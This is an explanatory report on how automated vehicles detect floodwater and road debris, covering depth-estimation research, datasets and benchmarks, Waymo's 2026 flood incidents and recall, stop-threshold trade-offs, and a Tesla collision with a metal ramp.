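*Mechanistic Interpretability-Guided Selective Fine-Tuning* describes an August 2026 model with a much smaller error of 0.40 centimetres. The model was tested on 16,000 computer-generated images made with the same software as its training images, all showing vehicles standing in water no deeper than 40 centimetres. Its error was 5.65 centimetres after training on scenes with one vehicle each, and fell to 0.40 after further training on scenes with several. More vehicles gave the model more wheels to compare, although the later images also had finer depth labels. A smaller version scored 98.6% on 300 real photographs, against 86.6% for an earlier method that sorts depth into classes. This benchmark accuracy is encouraging, but it does not establish an error of less than a centimetre in real floods.

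All these methods need a recognisable object in the water, such as another vehicle or a kerb. A car that reaches a flooded underpass late at night may be the only vehicle there. Kerbs are more dependable, but once the water covers a kerb, the kerb's height gives only a minimum depth.

A stored map of road height could fill this gap, because still water is level. If the car locates the water's edge and its map shows the road falling another 40 centimetres beyond it, the water should be about 40 centimetres deep at its deepest point. The patent *Systems and Methods for Automated Water Detection Using Visible Sensors* (Rankin, Matthies and Bellutta, 2016) already describes fitting each body of water to a horizontal plane at a measured height and rejecting apparent water on a slope. The remaining step would be to subtract the stored road height from the height of that plane.

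The calculation is sensitive to errors in locating the water's edge. On an approach that descends at 5%, misplacing the edge by one metre changes the estimated depth by 5 centimetres. The method also fails in flowing water, whose surface slopes, and it assumes that the road's shape still matches the map.

Floodwater can lift a manhole cover or wash out the ground under the asphalt, and the surface may look the same from above. A human driver can't see the bottom any better than an automated car's sensors can, and wheels, kerbs and maps do not reveal such damage. The best evidence is probably another car driving through, which shows how deep the water is and that the road can bear that car's weight, though only along its wheel tracks.

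### From military robots to FRED

Much of the early research came from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which wanted to keep unmanned military vehicles out of ponds. In 2004, Rankin and colleagues combined several weak clues from stereo colour cameras, using rules developed on 25 pairs of images. A patch of ground counted as water if it was both bright and smooth. A reflection that produced stereo points below the ground was enough on its own.

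By 2010, JPL had separate methods for detecting water at different distances. From about 20 to 100 metres, the software described in *Water Detection Based on Sky Reflections* (Rankin and Matthies, 2010) worked out which point in the sky each patch of ground would reflect if it were water, then compared the colour of the ground with the colour of that point. At closer range, where the water reflects less of the sky, a second detector used the way colour changes across a pool. This detector had a range of up to 30 metres, according to Tech Briefs. From the near edge of a pool to the far edge, brightness and colour saturation change in opposite directions, and more evenly than they do across soil or grass.

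Rankin, Matthies and Bellutta tested the sky method on a pond in three approaches, under clear, overcast and cloudy skies. It detected the pond every time from beyond 7 metres, with a false positive rate of at most 0.58%. But a flooded street often reflects less sky than a pond in open country.

JPL released no public dataset, so other researchers could not test their methods on the same images. In 2018, Han and colleagues published Puddle-1000, a set of 985 labelled photographs of wet roads. They also introduced the reflection attention unit, a component that directs a neural network towards reflections in the image. Puddle-1000 became a main benchmark, then disappeared when the service that stored it shut down. A night-time counterpart from 2024 is also hard to obtain.

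Malone, Demmel and Glaser (2026) published a replacement in May 2026, the Flooded Road Environments Dataset (*FRED*). They drove a sensor-equipped Renault Zoe as close to the water as was safe at five sites around Brisbane, mostly after major flooding in early 2025. Mount Cotton had puddles, Pullenvale had a stream across the road, and Cambogan, Holmview and Dairy Creek had extensive floods. They returned to all the sites except Mount Cotton to record them dry.

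FRED contains about 5,340 samples, each with front and rear camera images, a scan from a 64-beam lidar, and the car's position to within a few centimetres. The front camera images from the flooded runs have labels for water, road and everything else, which people checked and corrected. The lidar scans have no separate labels because so few points come back from the water, but researchers can transfer the image labels to the points that do come back.

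Malone and colleagues tested five models on the front camera images. They trained one of them, a modern network with a reflection attention unit, on the flooded run at Mount Cotton. The others came from earlier projects on urban floods, water in photographs, or off-road terrain. The scores are average intersection over union, in per cent:

| Model | Mount Cotton | Cambogan | Holmview | Pullenvale | Dairy Creek |
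|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLab V3 with reflection attention | 86.88 (training data) | 31.06 | 18.82 | 17.99 | 6.93 |
| V-Flood (urban floods) | 30.31 | 19.37 | 19.77 | 19.53 | 43.42 |
| YOLOv8 (water in photographs) | 19.22 | 12.35 | 25.00 | 24.88 | 0.00 |
| GA-Nav (off-road, RUGD data) | 21.78 | 13.59 | 17.00 | 20.83 | 0.00 |
| GA-Nav (off-road, RELLIS data) | 23.00 | 0.56 | 2.75 | 7.62 | 5.75 |

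The 86.88% shows only that the network could learn the images it trained on. On the other four sites, the network averaged about 19%, below V-Flood's 26%, even though V-Flood was not trained on any of the five sites. Part of that drop may be due to the change from puddles to floods, as well as the change of place. The network was also trained on images from a single drive, which is very little data.

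The scoring also makes the numbers hard to interpret. A frame with no water scores 100% if the model marks none, and 0% if it marks even a small patch. On a drive where a quarter of the frames had no water, a model that never marked anything would score 25%. A low score could therefore come from missed floods, false alarms or both, and Malone and colleagues do not give separate totals for the two.

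Their example images show both problems. At Cambogan, the network trained on Mount Cotton marked the flood fairly well from close up but missed most of it at a moderate distance, partly because distant water takes up little of the image. FRED's camera has about the same resolution as the example camera, on which a 10-metre stretch of water starting 60 metres away would fill about eight rows of pixels. At Holmview and Dairy Creek, the network mistook shadows and uneven road surfaces for water, which could cause phantom braking in a moving car.

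Flooding also made it harder for software to work out where the car was. Malone and colleagues tested eight methods that find a car's position by matching its camera image to stored pictures of the route, counting a match within 10 metres as correct. All eight were right every time on dry roads. On flooded roads, accuracy fell by an average of 5 to 8 percentage points for seven of them and by 18 for the eighth, CricaVPR. The worst site was Cambogan, where CricaVPR matched only 61% of images correctly. The stream at Pullenvale made almost no difference.

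The dry test was easy because the team recorded its images on the same days as the stored pictures. Some of the fall may therefore come from changes in light or vegetation between visits. But if water causes much of it, a car that relied on images alone could fail to locate itself on the map just when it needed the stored road height.

### What the results leave open about commercial cars

FRED's scores can't be used to estimate how often a robotaxi misses a flood, because the models worked from single camera images, without the lidar scans that FRED also provides, and none came from a company that operates driverless cars. Waymo also uses lidar and radar, and its engineers can train on private recordings from a large fleet. A car that compares successive frames can also detect a reflection shifting as the car approaches.

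Those advantages do not guarantee good flood detection. Companies that keep their cars away from flooded roads will collect fewer recordings of them, and smooth water can defeat several sensors at once. A 2023 patent application, *Methods and Apparatus for Characterizing Point Cloud Data for Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, describes software that recognises phantom lidar points caused by wet or icy roads and classes them as drivable or not, so that the car need not avoid objects that do not exist. Such a filter would reduce phantom braking, but it would have to keep any points that could reveal a flood.

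To say how well companies' cars recognise standing water, an outside researcher would need the companies' own detection rates, broken down by distance, depth and lighting. Those rates would still not show how a car responds to water once it has detected it. In San Antonio, a robotaxi detected water on the road and drove on.

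## Why did robotaxis drive into floodwater in 2026?

On the night of 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, Texas, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross. The car slowed but kept going, and the flood swept it into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt.

Waymo's cars had got stuck in floodwater before. Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date* mentions cars that got stuck in Phoenix with passengers on board, including during a storm in September 2025. High water caught another empty car in San Antonio about two weeks before the creek incident. But the loss of the car on 20 April led to a recall, which made public what the software had detected.

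### Recall 26E026

Waymo described the incident in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo wrote that on higher-speed roads the car "may slow but not stop in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane", but it left the field for the cause blank. The recall covers 3,791 of Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation automated driving systems, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

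On this account, the car detected the floodwater, which many research models fail to do, but then made the wrong decision. The word "potentially" leaves some doubt about where the error began. Waymo has not published the probability its software assigned to the water being impassable. If it was 40%, the planner was clearly at fault for driving on. If it was a tiny fraction of a per cent, the planner was acting on a bad estimate, and the error lay at least partly in perception.

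Waymo also did not report how far the car was from the water when it detected it. At 40 mph on a wet road, a car that reacts in half a second and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 49 metres to stop. If the car was closer than that when the software recognised the flood, it could only have slowed down before reaching the water. But Waymo described the defect as a problem with how its cars respond to floods on faster roads and did not mention insufficient braking distance, so late detection seems the less likely explanation.

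Slowing down helps in shallow water, where the main danger is losing grip, but it helps much less in a deep flood. A 2.2-tonne car with an underside of 8 square metres will float once the water rises about 28 centimetres above that underside, at least until water leaks in. Its tyres lose grip well before then, and a current can push it sideways whatever the car's speed.

Waymo narrowed its operating limits on the day of the incident. It added weather-related controls and changed its maps to keep the cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a recall. Because Waymo owns all the affected cars, it could apply these restrictions to the whole fleet at once.

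Waymo did not describe any change to how its cars respond to floodwater as part of this interim remedy, though some news reports called the remedy a software update. A car that reached deep water on a fast road despite the new restrictions would presumably still have slowed down and driven in.

Waymo wrote in the report that it was still developing the final remedy. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), an 11 May letter to the company, listed the remedy as "not supplied" and required an amended report. No amended report appears to be public as of early December 2026. Waymo moved faster on a separate recall over freeway construction zones. It decided on that recall on 8 June and had installed new software on every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

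The local news site SFist seems to have been mistaken in reporting that a federal investigation prompted the flood recall. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* listed two open NHTSA investigations of Waymo in May, one about a child struck near a school and the other about school buses.

### Two accounts of the Atlanta flood

The new restrictions failed in Atlanta on 20 May, a month after the San Antonio incident. More than 2 inches (5 centimetres) of rain fell during the afternoon rush hour, and debris had clogged the storm drains. The water submerged several ordinary cars and closed part of a major highway.

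An empty Waymo car got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta, and Waymo had to recover it. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, citing a company statement, says the car "encountered a flooded roadway and came to a complete stop". That wording leaves unclear whether the software stopped the car too late or the water stopped it. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) describes video of at least one Waymo car stalled on North Avenue with water almost up to its headlights.

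Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, was riding in another Waymo car that afternoon. Her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. The car first pulled into a flooded church car park for safety and got stuck there until a customer service agent reversed it out.

About 15 minutes later, near Morehouse College, Knudsen's car drove into a flooded road "at normal speed", by her account. It jerked, stopped for 5 to 10 minutes and then got out by itself. Near Mechanicsville, it reached a flooded stretch under a bridge. Other cars were getting through fairly easily in the left lane, but it took the right lane, which had more water, and an agent had to reverse it out again.

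Knudsen said she was surprised that the car could not sense the water ahead. A car that enters a flood at normal speed has probably missed the water or mistaken it for a harmless puddle. But Knudsen gave a more cautious account to a television station, saying that the car did not slow down as much as she expected and that the pool was not "incredibly deep" (The Washington Times, 2026).

Her two descriptions suggest different causes. If the car did not slow down, the software probably failed to detect the water or recognise the danger. If it slowed a little and carried on, it behaved much like the car in San Antonio. Waymo could settle the question from the car's speed record and the list of objects its software detected.

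The failure at the bridge seems to have been different, because other cars were showing that the left lane was passable. Either the software did not use that evidence, or it did and the planner chose the right lane anyway.

Waymo told the newspaper that only one car in Atlanta needed recovery and that "a handful" of others were "temporarily waylaid". It blamed the "unpredicted and rapid nature of this storm", which flooded streets before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory. The company added that these alerts are only one input to its weather monitoring, but told FOX 5 Atlanta that none of its other internal triggers had taken effect by then either.

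Waymo's account and Knudsen's are compatible because they mostly explain different things. The lack of a warning explains why the cars were still carrying passengers when the streets flooded, but not why a car with cameras, lidar and radar drove into the water in front of it.

The recall also covered only faster roads, so it did not address cars getting stuck in places like the church car park. None of these reports gives the speed limits of the Atlanta streets, so it is unclear whether the recall covered those.

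Waymo stopped service in Atlanta for about a week. It also paused in Nashville, Austin, Dallas and Houston because of severe weather. San Antonio had been without rides since April.

### How sure should a car be before it stops?

A rule that would have stopped a robotaxi from driving into a creek could cause trouble elsewhere, as the following example shows. The numbers are invented, and Waymo has not published the rule that its cars use.

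Suppose stopping for a patch of water does 1 unit of harm, through delay and inconvenience to other traffic, and driving into an impassable flood does 1,000. If the water has a probability p of being impassable, driving on does 1,000 × p units of harm on average. Stopping does less harm whenever p is greater than 1/1,000, or 0.1%. A car that follows this rule should stop even when it is 99.8% sure that the water is passable.

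Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 patches of water in ordinary rain, and 10 of them are impassable. The perception software flags 9 of the 10 as dangerous, but it also flags 5% of the harmless patches, or about 500. A flagged patch then has a 1.8% chance of being impassable. That is well above the threshold, so the cars should stop for all 509, even though about 500 of those stops will be needless.

Stopping is more dangerous on a fast road because the vehicle behind may not stop in time. If that risk raises the harm from stopping to 20 units, the threshold rises to 20/1,000, or 2%. The 1.8% chance is now just below the threshold, so the car should drive through the same water it would have stopped for on a quiet street.

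| Rule | Stops | Floods entered | Total cost on quiet streets | Total cost on fast roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop for water | 0 | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Stop for flagged water | 509 | 1 | 1,509 | 11,180 |
| Stop for all water | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 200,000 |

A planner that makes trade-offs this way could produce the behaviour in the recall, in which a car detects possible deep water on a fast road and does not stop. This may be why Waymo limited its description of the defect to higher-speed roads, but that is a guess because the cause was left blank.

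The result depends heavily on how bad each outcome is. If hitting deep water at speed is twice as bad as rolling into it slowly, the threshold on the fast road drops to 1%, and the car should stop after all. Both cars caught in San Antonio's floods were empty. With a passenger on board, a ratio of 1,000 may be far too low, and at 100,000 the threshold on a quiet street would be 0.001%.

Whether the car should stop depends as much on the weather as on the consequences of a mistake. In a severe storm, perhaps 500 of the 10,000 patches are impassable. With the same software, a flagged patch then has about a 49% chance of being impassable, and the car should stop for it even on a fast road. On quiet streets it should stop for all water, because even an unflagged patch has about a 0.6% chance of being impassable.

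By this reasoning, a planner that took flood warnings into account should have needed much less evidence from the sensors to stop the car in San Antonio. Two flash flood warnings, both marked as a "considerable" threat, were in effect in the area on 20 April, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. The airport recorded 4.42 inches (11 centimetres) of rain that day.

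A real car can also make the choice in stages. Slowing down early gives it time to look at the water from closer up and to check for traffic behind before braking harder. At 20 km/h, it could wait until it was about 7 metres from the water's edge to make the final decision. Slowing down was therefore a reasonable first move in San Antonio, but it was a mistake to continue into the water while its depth was still in doubt.

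SFist points to a video of an earlier Waymo car that stopped in traffic because of a small puddle, and suggests that the company later overcorrected by making its cars slow down without stopping. That explanation is speculation, but a single threshold for stopping would create such a trade-off. Raising it would reduce needless stops but send more cars into floods, and lowering it would do the reverse. Only better depth estimates or a safer way to stop could reduce both errors.

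### Stopped in the middle of San Francisco

Waymo resumed rides in San Antonio in September, about five months after suspending them. It had adjusted its alerts to react faster to weather changes and updated its software to detect floodwater better and route around it, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). Unlike the interim remedy, these updates were meant to change how the cars drive. On 14 October the company opened the service to everyone in the city, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026).

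A month later, on 18 November, a storm dropped 2.31 inches (5.9 centimetres) of rain on downtown San Francisco, the most for that date since 1918. The city's mayor said at least five Waymo cars stopped on flooded streets. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) describes one at Oak and Cole streets that stopped in the lane with the least water, blocking the best way through for other traffic.

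Amy Gutiérrez was a passenger in a car that stopped at Fell Street and Masonic Avenue. After half an hour of failed attempts, Waymo staff moved it remotely to the right-hand lane. Because the car could still move, the software, rather than water damage, had probably stopped it. Water may have disabled other cars, since Infobae describes one on Bayshore Boulevard as out of action.

Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) described the cars as "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water. If they could have driven through it but stopped, the error was the opposite of the one in San Antonio. A lower threshold for stopping would have this effect, since cars would drive into creeks less often but block traffic more often. But nobody outside Waymo has the logs, and a handful of cars in one storm is too little evidence to show that the September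 software changed the threshold.

The incidents also show that the worked example leaves out some of the harm a stop can do. It treats every stop on a quiet street as equally minor, but a stop in the middle of a flooded junction can hold up an ambulance, and several stops at once can jam a district. A car that recognises a flood from 50 metres away can pull over or turn off, while one that recognises it on reaching the water has few good places left to stop.

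### What weather-based pauses can prevent

Waymo suspended rides across the Bay Area at about 11 that morning and restored them the next day. It suspended them again from 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, this time before the weather arrived. WSB Radio's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) lists the reasons as forecasts of severe storms, unusually high tides and official safety advice. Waymo also wanted to keep roads clear for emergency crews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

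A major advantage of pausing service over improving the software is that it works even if the car cannot recognise water. Pausing also suits tides and large Pacific storms, because forecasters can predict them days ahead. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* describes how Waymo paused its service there in December 2025 in response to a flash flood warning and resumed it once conditions allowed.

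Pausing service leaves a whole city without robotaxis, including on streets that stay dry. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, told Transport Topics that a pause was the responsible choice in the short term. In the long term, he said, "you can't have a robotaxi service that can't function in inclement weather". People still have to get to work and to hospital when it rains, and a city that depended on robotaxis would lose them when other transport was also under strain.

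A pause in service also has to begin early enough. On 18 November, Waymo had been watching the storm for hours and had already reduced the number of cars on the road, yet at least five still got stuck. In San Antonio, the lost car was driving even though flash flood warnings were in effect that day. The information was available in both cities, so an earlier or stricter trigger could have kept those cars off the road. It would also have cancelled many rides on days when no flood followed, the same trade-off that each car faces with puddles.

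Robotaxis can remain on the streets while rides are suspended. Some empty Waymo cars drove to charging stations on the night of 18 November, while the service was suspended. In May, cars were driving around San Antonio without riders, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Suspending rides protects passengers, but an empty car can still block a road or float into a creek.

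In Atlanta, the water arrived before the official alerts, so changing a trigger based on those alerts could not have solved the problem. Rain forecasts also predict flooding imperfectly, because a street with clogged drains may flood in a downpour that clear drains would carry away. Waymo's own cars could provide an earlier warning. If one met deep water, the company could close that road to the rest of the fleet within seconds, but the first car would still have to recognise the flood and stop in time.

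Map restrictions can keep robotaxis out of some floodwater by closing low-lying roads to them whenever rain is likely. These restrictions work best where water has collected before, and someone has to know which roads those are.

These precautions don't work against a burst water main, which can flood a street at the top of a hill on a dry day, when forecasts and weather sensors show no rain. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked Waymo how one of its cars would respond to such a flood, and the company did not answer.

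## Why do automated cars hit debris lying on the road?

Debris is hard to recognise on a fast road because the car has to do so from more than 100 metres away, and the debris could be almost anything. It should still be easier to detect than a hole or a flood, because it sticks up from the road and most of it is solid enough to show up in both camera images and lidar data.

### How far ahead the car has to see

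At 75 mph (121 km/h), a car covers 33.5 metres every second. If the software takes half a second to react and the car then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the car travels about 17 metres before braking and another 94 before stopping, about 110 in total. At that distance, an object 15 centimetres high spans about 0.08 degrees, or three rows of pixels on the example camera used earlier for potholes.

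| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Angle filled by a 15 cm object | Pixel rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 22 m | 0.40° | about 15 |
| 50 mph | 53 m | 0.16° | about 6 |
| 75 mph | 110 m | 0.08° | about 3 |

If the software recognises the object only from 60 metres away, the car will still be doing about 55 mph on impact. Lidar may not give an earlier warning. If its layers of pulses are 0.2 degrees apart, the gaps between them at 110 metres are more than twice the height of the object, so each sweep has only about a 40% chance of hitting the object.

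### Why a ladder can pass for road

A segmentation network, which labels every pixel of an image, typically chooses from the 19 classes of the Cityscapes street scenes. These include road, pavement, car and person, but not ladder or metal ramp. For each pixel, the network gives every class a score z, then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_19)]

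The class probabilities always add up to 100%, so the network has no way to output "none of these". Suppose a pixel on a steel ramp scores 6 for road, 3 for pavement and 0 for everything else. The network labels it road with 92% confidence. If every score were 5 points lower, so that no class matched well, the confidence would still be 92%, because it depends only on the differences between scores. In *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) describe such confident errors as a fundamental limitation of networks with fixed classes. The planner then receives a description of clear road.

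A detector that draws boxes round objects can fail more simply, by drawing no box round something that resembles none of its classes.

Some debris belongs to a known class. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fallen tree, which counts as vegetation wherever it lies. A network could label the tree correctly without signalling to the planner that it blocks the lane.

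### Finding an object without naming it

Anomaly segmentation scores each pixel by how badly it fits the known classes, then marks the pixels above a threshold. The oldest version marks pixels whose most likely class has a low softmax probability, so it would miss the ramp in the example. A later method, MaxLogit, uses the highest raw class score instead. That score falls from 6 to 1 when every class matches poorly, even though the softmax confidence stays at 92%.

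Newer methods build a statistical model of ordinary street scenes. De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) describe one of the most accurate, PixOOD, in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*. It splits the image into patches 14 pixels square and uses a large pretrained network to convert each patch into a list of numbers. For every known class, PixOOD measures how strongly the patch resembles the class and how far it is from the nearest stored example. It then calculates the share of ordinary patches of that class that fit no better than this one. The anomaly score is 1 minus the highest of these shares. A patch that fits "road" no better than the worst 2% of real road patches, and fits every other class even worse, scores 0.98. An object three pixels high fills only about a fifth of a patch's height, so distant debris may barely change the score.

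Other methods paste objects from unrelated photographs into street scenes and train the network to flag them as debris. Shoeb and colleagues warn that the network may learn the pasted objects too well and miss new ones. *LARAD* (2026) describes a way to make the network use an object's position as well as its appearance. Its developers moved background objects from the Cityscapes scenes onto the road, where their texture and lighting still matched the surroundings. That could help with the fallen tree. The method still raised false alarms, for example over a carriage and some distant mountains.

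*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) describes software that outlines the road and looks for areas inside the outline that the network did not label as road. It uses a model trained on images and text to compare each area with short descriptions of the 19 known classes, and dismisses the area if one of them matches well. This removes cars and pedestrians but should keep a ladder. The software cannot detect the ladder if the network has labelled it as road.

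All these methods need a threshold. *OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) shows that using a single threshold for the whole image can fail. A low threshold marked all of an unfamiliar object but also much of the background, while a higher one removed the false alarms but missed part of the object. Their system sets the threshold lower where a separate detector finds a likely object.

A second approach ignores classes and relies on shape. An occupancy network divides the space around the car into small cubes and estimates whether each is empty or filled. The planner avoids the filled ones, whether they contain a sofa or a crate. Cube size limits what the network can represent, since a 15-centimetre object fills less than half the height of a 40-centimetre cube.

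A lidar height check is simpler. It works like the surface fitting used for potholes, but flags points above the road instead of below it. At long range, this requires a very accurate estimate of the road's slope. An error of 0.1 degrees shifts the estimated road height by 19 centimetres at 110 metres, enough to hide a 15-centimetre object or cause a false detection.

Tracking over several video frames can make either approach more reliable. If errors were independent from frame to frame, and a patch of road triggered a false alarm in 1 frame out of 100, requiring three alarms in a row would reduce the rate to one in a million. The real reduction is smaller because a tar stain that looks like an object in one frame will probably look like one in the next. At 10 frames per second, a car doing 75 mph also covers almost 7 metres while the system waits for the two extra frames.

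*Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (Rai, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) compared methods that process single images with methods that use video. On one set of recordings, the best video method scored 60.5% for finding obstacle pixels, against 43.0% for the best image method. But an image method was better at finding whole obstacles, and on another set the best image method beat the same video method by 86.2% to 57.2%. The paper's new models learned from only two consecutive frames at a time, so these results do not show what longer tracking could achieve.

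### What the benchmark scores measure

Researchers mostly test these methods on three public benchmarks. *Lost and Found*, from 2016, contains German street scenes with small objects on the road. Nine kinds of object in its test images do not appear in its training images. *Fishyscapes* includes a relabelled subset of *Lost and Found* and a set of street scenes with artificially added objects. The obstacle track of *SegmentMeIfYouCan* has 327 test images, some taken at night or in snow, with 388 obstacles of 31 kinds.

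The main score is average precision. The software gives each pixel an anomaly score and marks those above a threshold, which the benchmark lowers in steps. At each step, precision is the share of marked pixels that belong to an obstacle, and recall is the share of obstacle pixels that are marked. Average precision summarises precision over all levels of recall, and 100% is perfect. A second score, FPR95, is the share of ordinary pixels marked by mistake when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels.

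On the *Fishyscapes* selection from *Lost and Found*, reported average precision has risen from 6% to over 90% in ten years:

| Method | Year | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 2016 | 6.0% |
| MaxLogit | 2019 | 18.8% |
| Standardized max logits | 2021 | 36.6% |
| RbA, trained with pasted objects | 2023 | 70.8% |
| Yan and Elger's road outline method | 2026 | 75.0% |
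| SAFe | 2026 | 81.3% |
| PixOOD, journal version | 2026 | 93.6% |

The top figure, which comes from *LARAD*, is doubtful. *LARAD*'s own method scored 77.8%. Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, ran PixOOD on the *Fishyscapes* validation images and got only 40.6%. They do not explain the gap, which could come from different software versions, image sizes or scoring rules. Another method, Mask2Anomaly, scores 46.0% in *LARAD* and in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), but 69.4% in Yan and Elger's comparison. Such discrepancies are too small to explain the rise since 2016, but they make the ranking of the leading methods uncertain.

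SAFe has the best recent result on the *SegmentMeIfYouCan* obstacle track, with an average precision of 95.5% and an FPR95 of 0.04%. It estimates how likely each part of the image would be in an ordinary street scene, then uses Meta's *SAM 3* segmentation model to group the pixels into objects and average the score over each one. It also gives the lowest anomaly score to anything *SAM 3* identifies as road, pavement, terrain, vegetation or sky. This removes many false alarms, but if *SAM 3* labels a plank as part of the road, SAFe misses the plank. On the *Fishyscapes* images, the grouping and removal steps together raised SAFe's average precision from 60.4% to 81.3%, but they also raised its FPR95 from 2.5% to 11.0%, possibly in part because they removed real obstacles.

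SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics processor, during which a car at 75 mph travels about 260 metres. De Martino and colleagues sped up PixOOD to 75 images per second on a computer designed for vehicles and robots, but to reach that speed they shrank the images to 640 pixels wide. At that width, an object three rows high in a 2,048-pixel-wide image would be only one row high. They measured accuracy on *Lost and Found* at full size, so the speed and accuracy figures come from different settings.

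Scoring by pixels also gives the most weight to nearby objects. On the example camera, a box 50 centimetres wide and high fills about 5,100 pixels at 15 metres but only about 95 at 110 metres. Software that marked the nearer box perfectly and missed the distant one would find 98% of the obstacle pixels. At 75 mph, the car could have stopped only for the distant box.

Scores for whole objects are lower. In the comparison by Shoeb and colleagues, RbA had the highest average precision on the *SegmentMeIfYouCan* obstacle track, at 95.1%, but its F1 score for whole obstacles was 57.4%. SAFe's average precision for whole objects was 41.7% on the obstacle track and 32.6% on the *Fishyscapes* images. Inaccurate outlines also lower this score, so the 32.6% does not mean that SAFe missed two-thirds of the objects.

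### False alarms outside the road

In July 2026, de Martino and colleagues criticised the benchmarks for counting errors only on or near the road. Pixels showing buildings, trees or sky do not affect the score, even if the software marks them as obstacles. To measure the effect, they tested their version of PixOOD on *Lost and Found* under the usual rules and then on the full image:

| Pixels scored | Average precision | FPR95 |
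|---|---|---|
| Road region only | 87.46% | 1.81% |
| Full image | 0.20% | 70.49% |

Each image has about 2.1 million pixels (2,048 × 1,024). An error rate of 1.81% over the whole image would produce about 38,000 false pixels, and the measured rate of 70.49% produces nearly 1.5 million. Even SAFe's 0.04%, if it held outside the road, would produce about 840. On the example camera, an object 15 centimetres high and 30 wide fills about 17 pixels at 110 metres. A filter that discarded small groups of pixels would remove much of the noise, but could also remove the object.

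The criticism is fair to the extent that a car has to process the whole image. But a planner can discard an alarm on a rooftop if it has an outline of the road, so a 70% false alarm rate over the image would not make the car brake 70% of the time. Some of the pixels counted as errors may also show things that really are unfamiliar, such as an unusual object on the pavement. Still, a car using PixOOD would depend heavily on its outline of the road. That outline is hardest to draw on bends and crests, and an object at the edge of the lane may fall outside it.

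### Ladders and boxes in three dimensions

Most of these benchmarks use only camera images. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) describes lidar as promising for detecting unknown objects, because it records detailed shapes and copes with changes in lighting. In October 2026, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues published a benchmark that tests this with real objects (*DriveOSS*). They placed ladders, wooden boards, boxes, chairs and other items on or beside the road, and recorded debris they came across while driving. The dataset has 12,661 lidar sweeps with matching images from six cameras, taken in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and at night.

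The results were poor. The model with the highest average precision, 12.57%, had an FPR95 of 100%, meaning that to catch 95% of the debris points it would have had to flag every ordinary point too. The LIDO method had the lowest FPR95, 32.66%. Adding camera images did not consistently help. It improved one model's results with some of the five ways of calculating the anomaly score, but with all five it made another model worse at ranking debris above ordinary points.

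Debris is so rare in the data that even a moderate error rate produces far more false detections than true ones. The test sweeps average about 308 debris points each. If a sweep also has 100,000 ordinary points, LIDO would catch about 290 of the debris points and wrongly flag about 33,000 ordinary points. The overlap between predicted and true debris would then be about 0.9%, close to the 1.07% that Yan and colleagues measured.

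That 1.07% partly reflects the threshold, which Yan and colleagues set to catch 95% of the debris in a separate set of recordings. A stricter threshold would miss more debris but raise fewer false alarms. The benchmark also evaluates points all around the car, so its scores are not comparable with camera scores that cover only the road. The models processed each sweep separately, whereas a car could combine several. Yan and colleagues plan to study successive sweeps and extend the benchmark to occupancy prediction.

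### The Tesla that hit a metal ramp

In September 2025, two Tesla enthusiasts published video of their attempt to cross the United States using Full Self-Driving (Supervised). About 60 miles (97 kilometres) after leaving San Diego, their Model Y hit a metal ramp on the highway at about 75 mph. The software did not brake or swerve, according to *Tesla Fan Attempts Coast-To-Coast FSD Drive* (Dnistran, 2025). The car briefly left the ground, but nobody was hurt.

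Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is driver assistance, so the driver was responsible for avoiding the ramp. Electrek's *Tesla influencers tried Elon Musk’s coast-to-coast self-driving, crashed before 60 miles* (2025) says that the passenger noticed the object early, but the driver had no hands on the wheel until the last second. Carscoops adds that the passenger first guessed it was roadkill. The people in the car therefore saw the object in time but did not recognise the danger, and the software may have made the same mistake.

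The video does not show what went wrong in the software. The software may have missed the ramp, classified it as a mark on the road, or detected it and classified it as something the car could drive over. The repair estimate of more than $22,000 overstates the damage from the collision, because about $17,000 was for a battery that already had a fault. Tesla replaced the battery under warranty.

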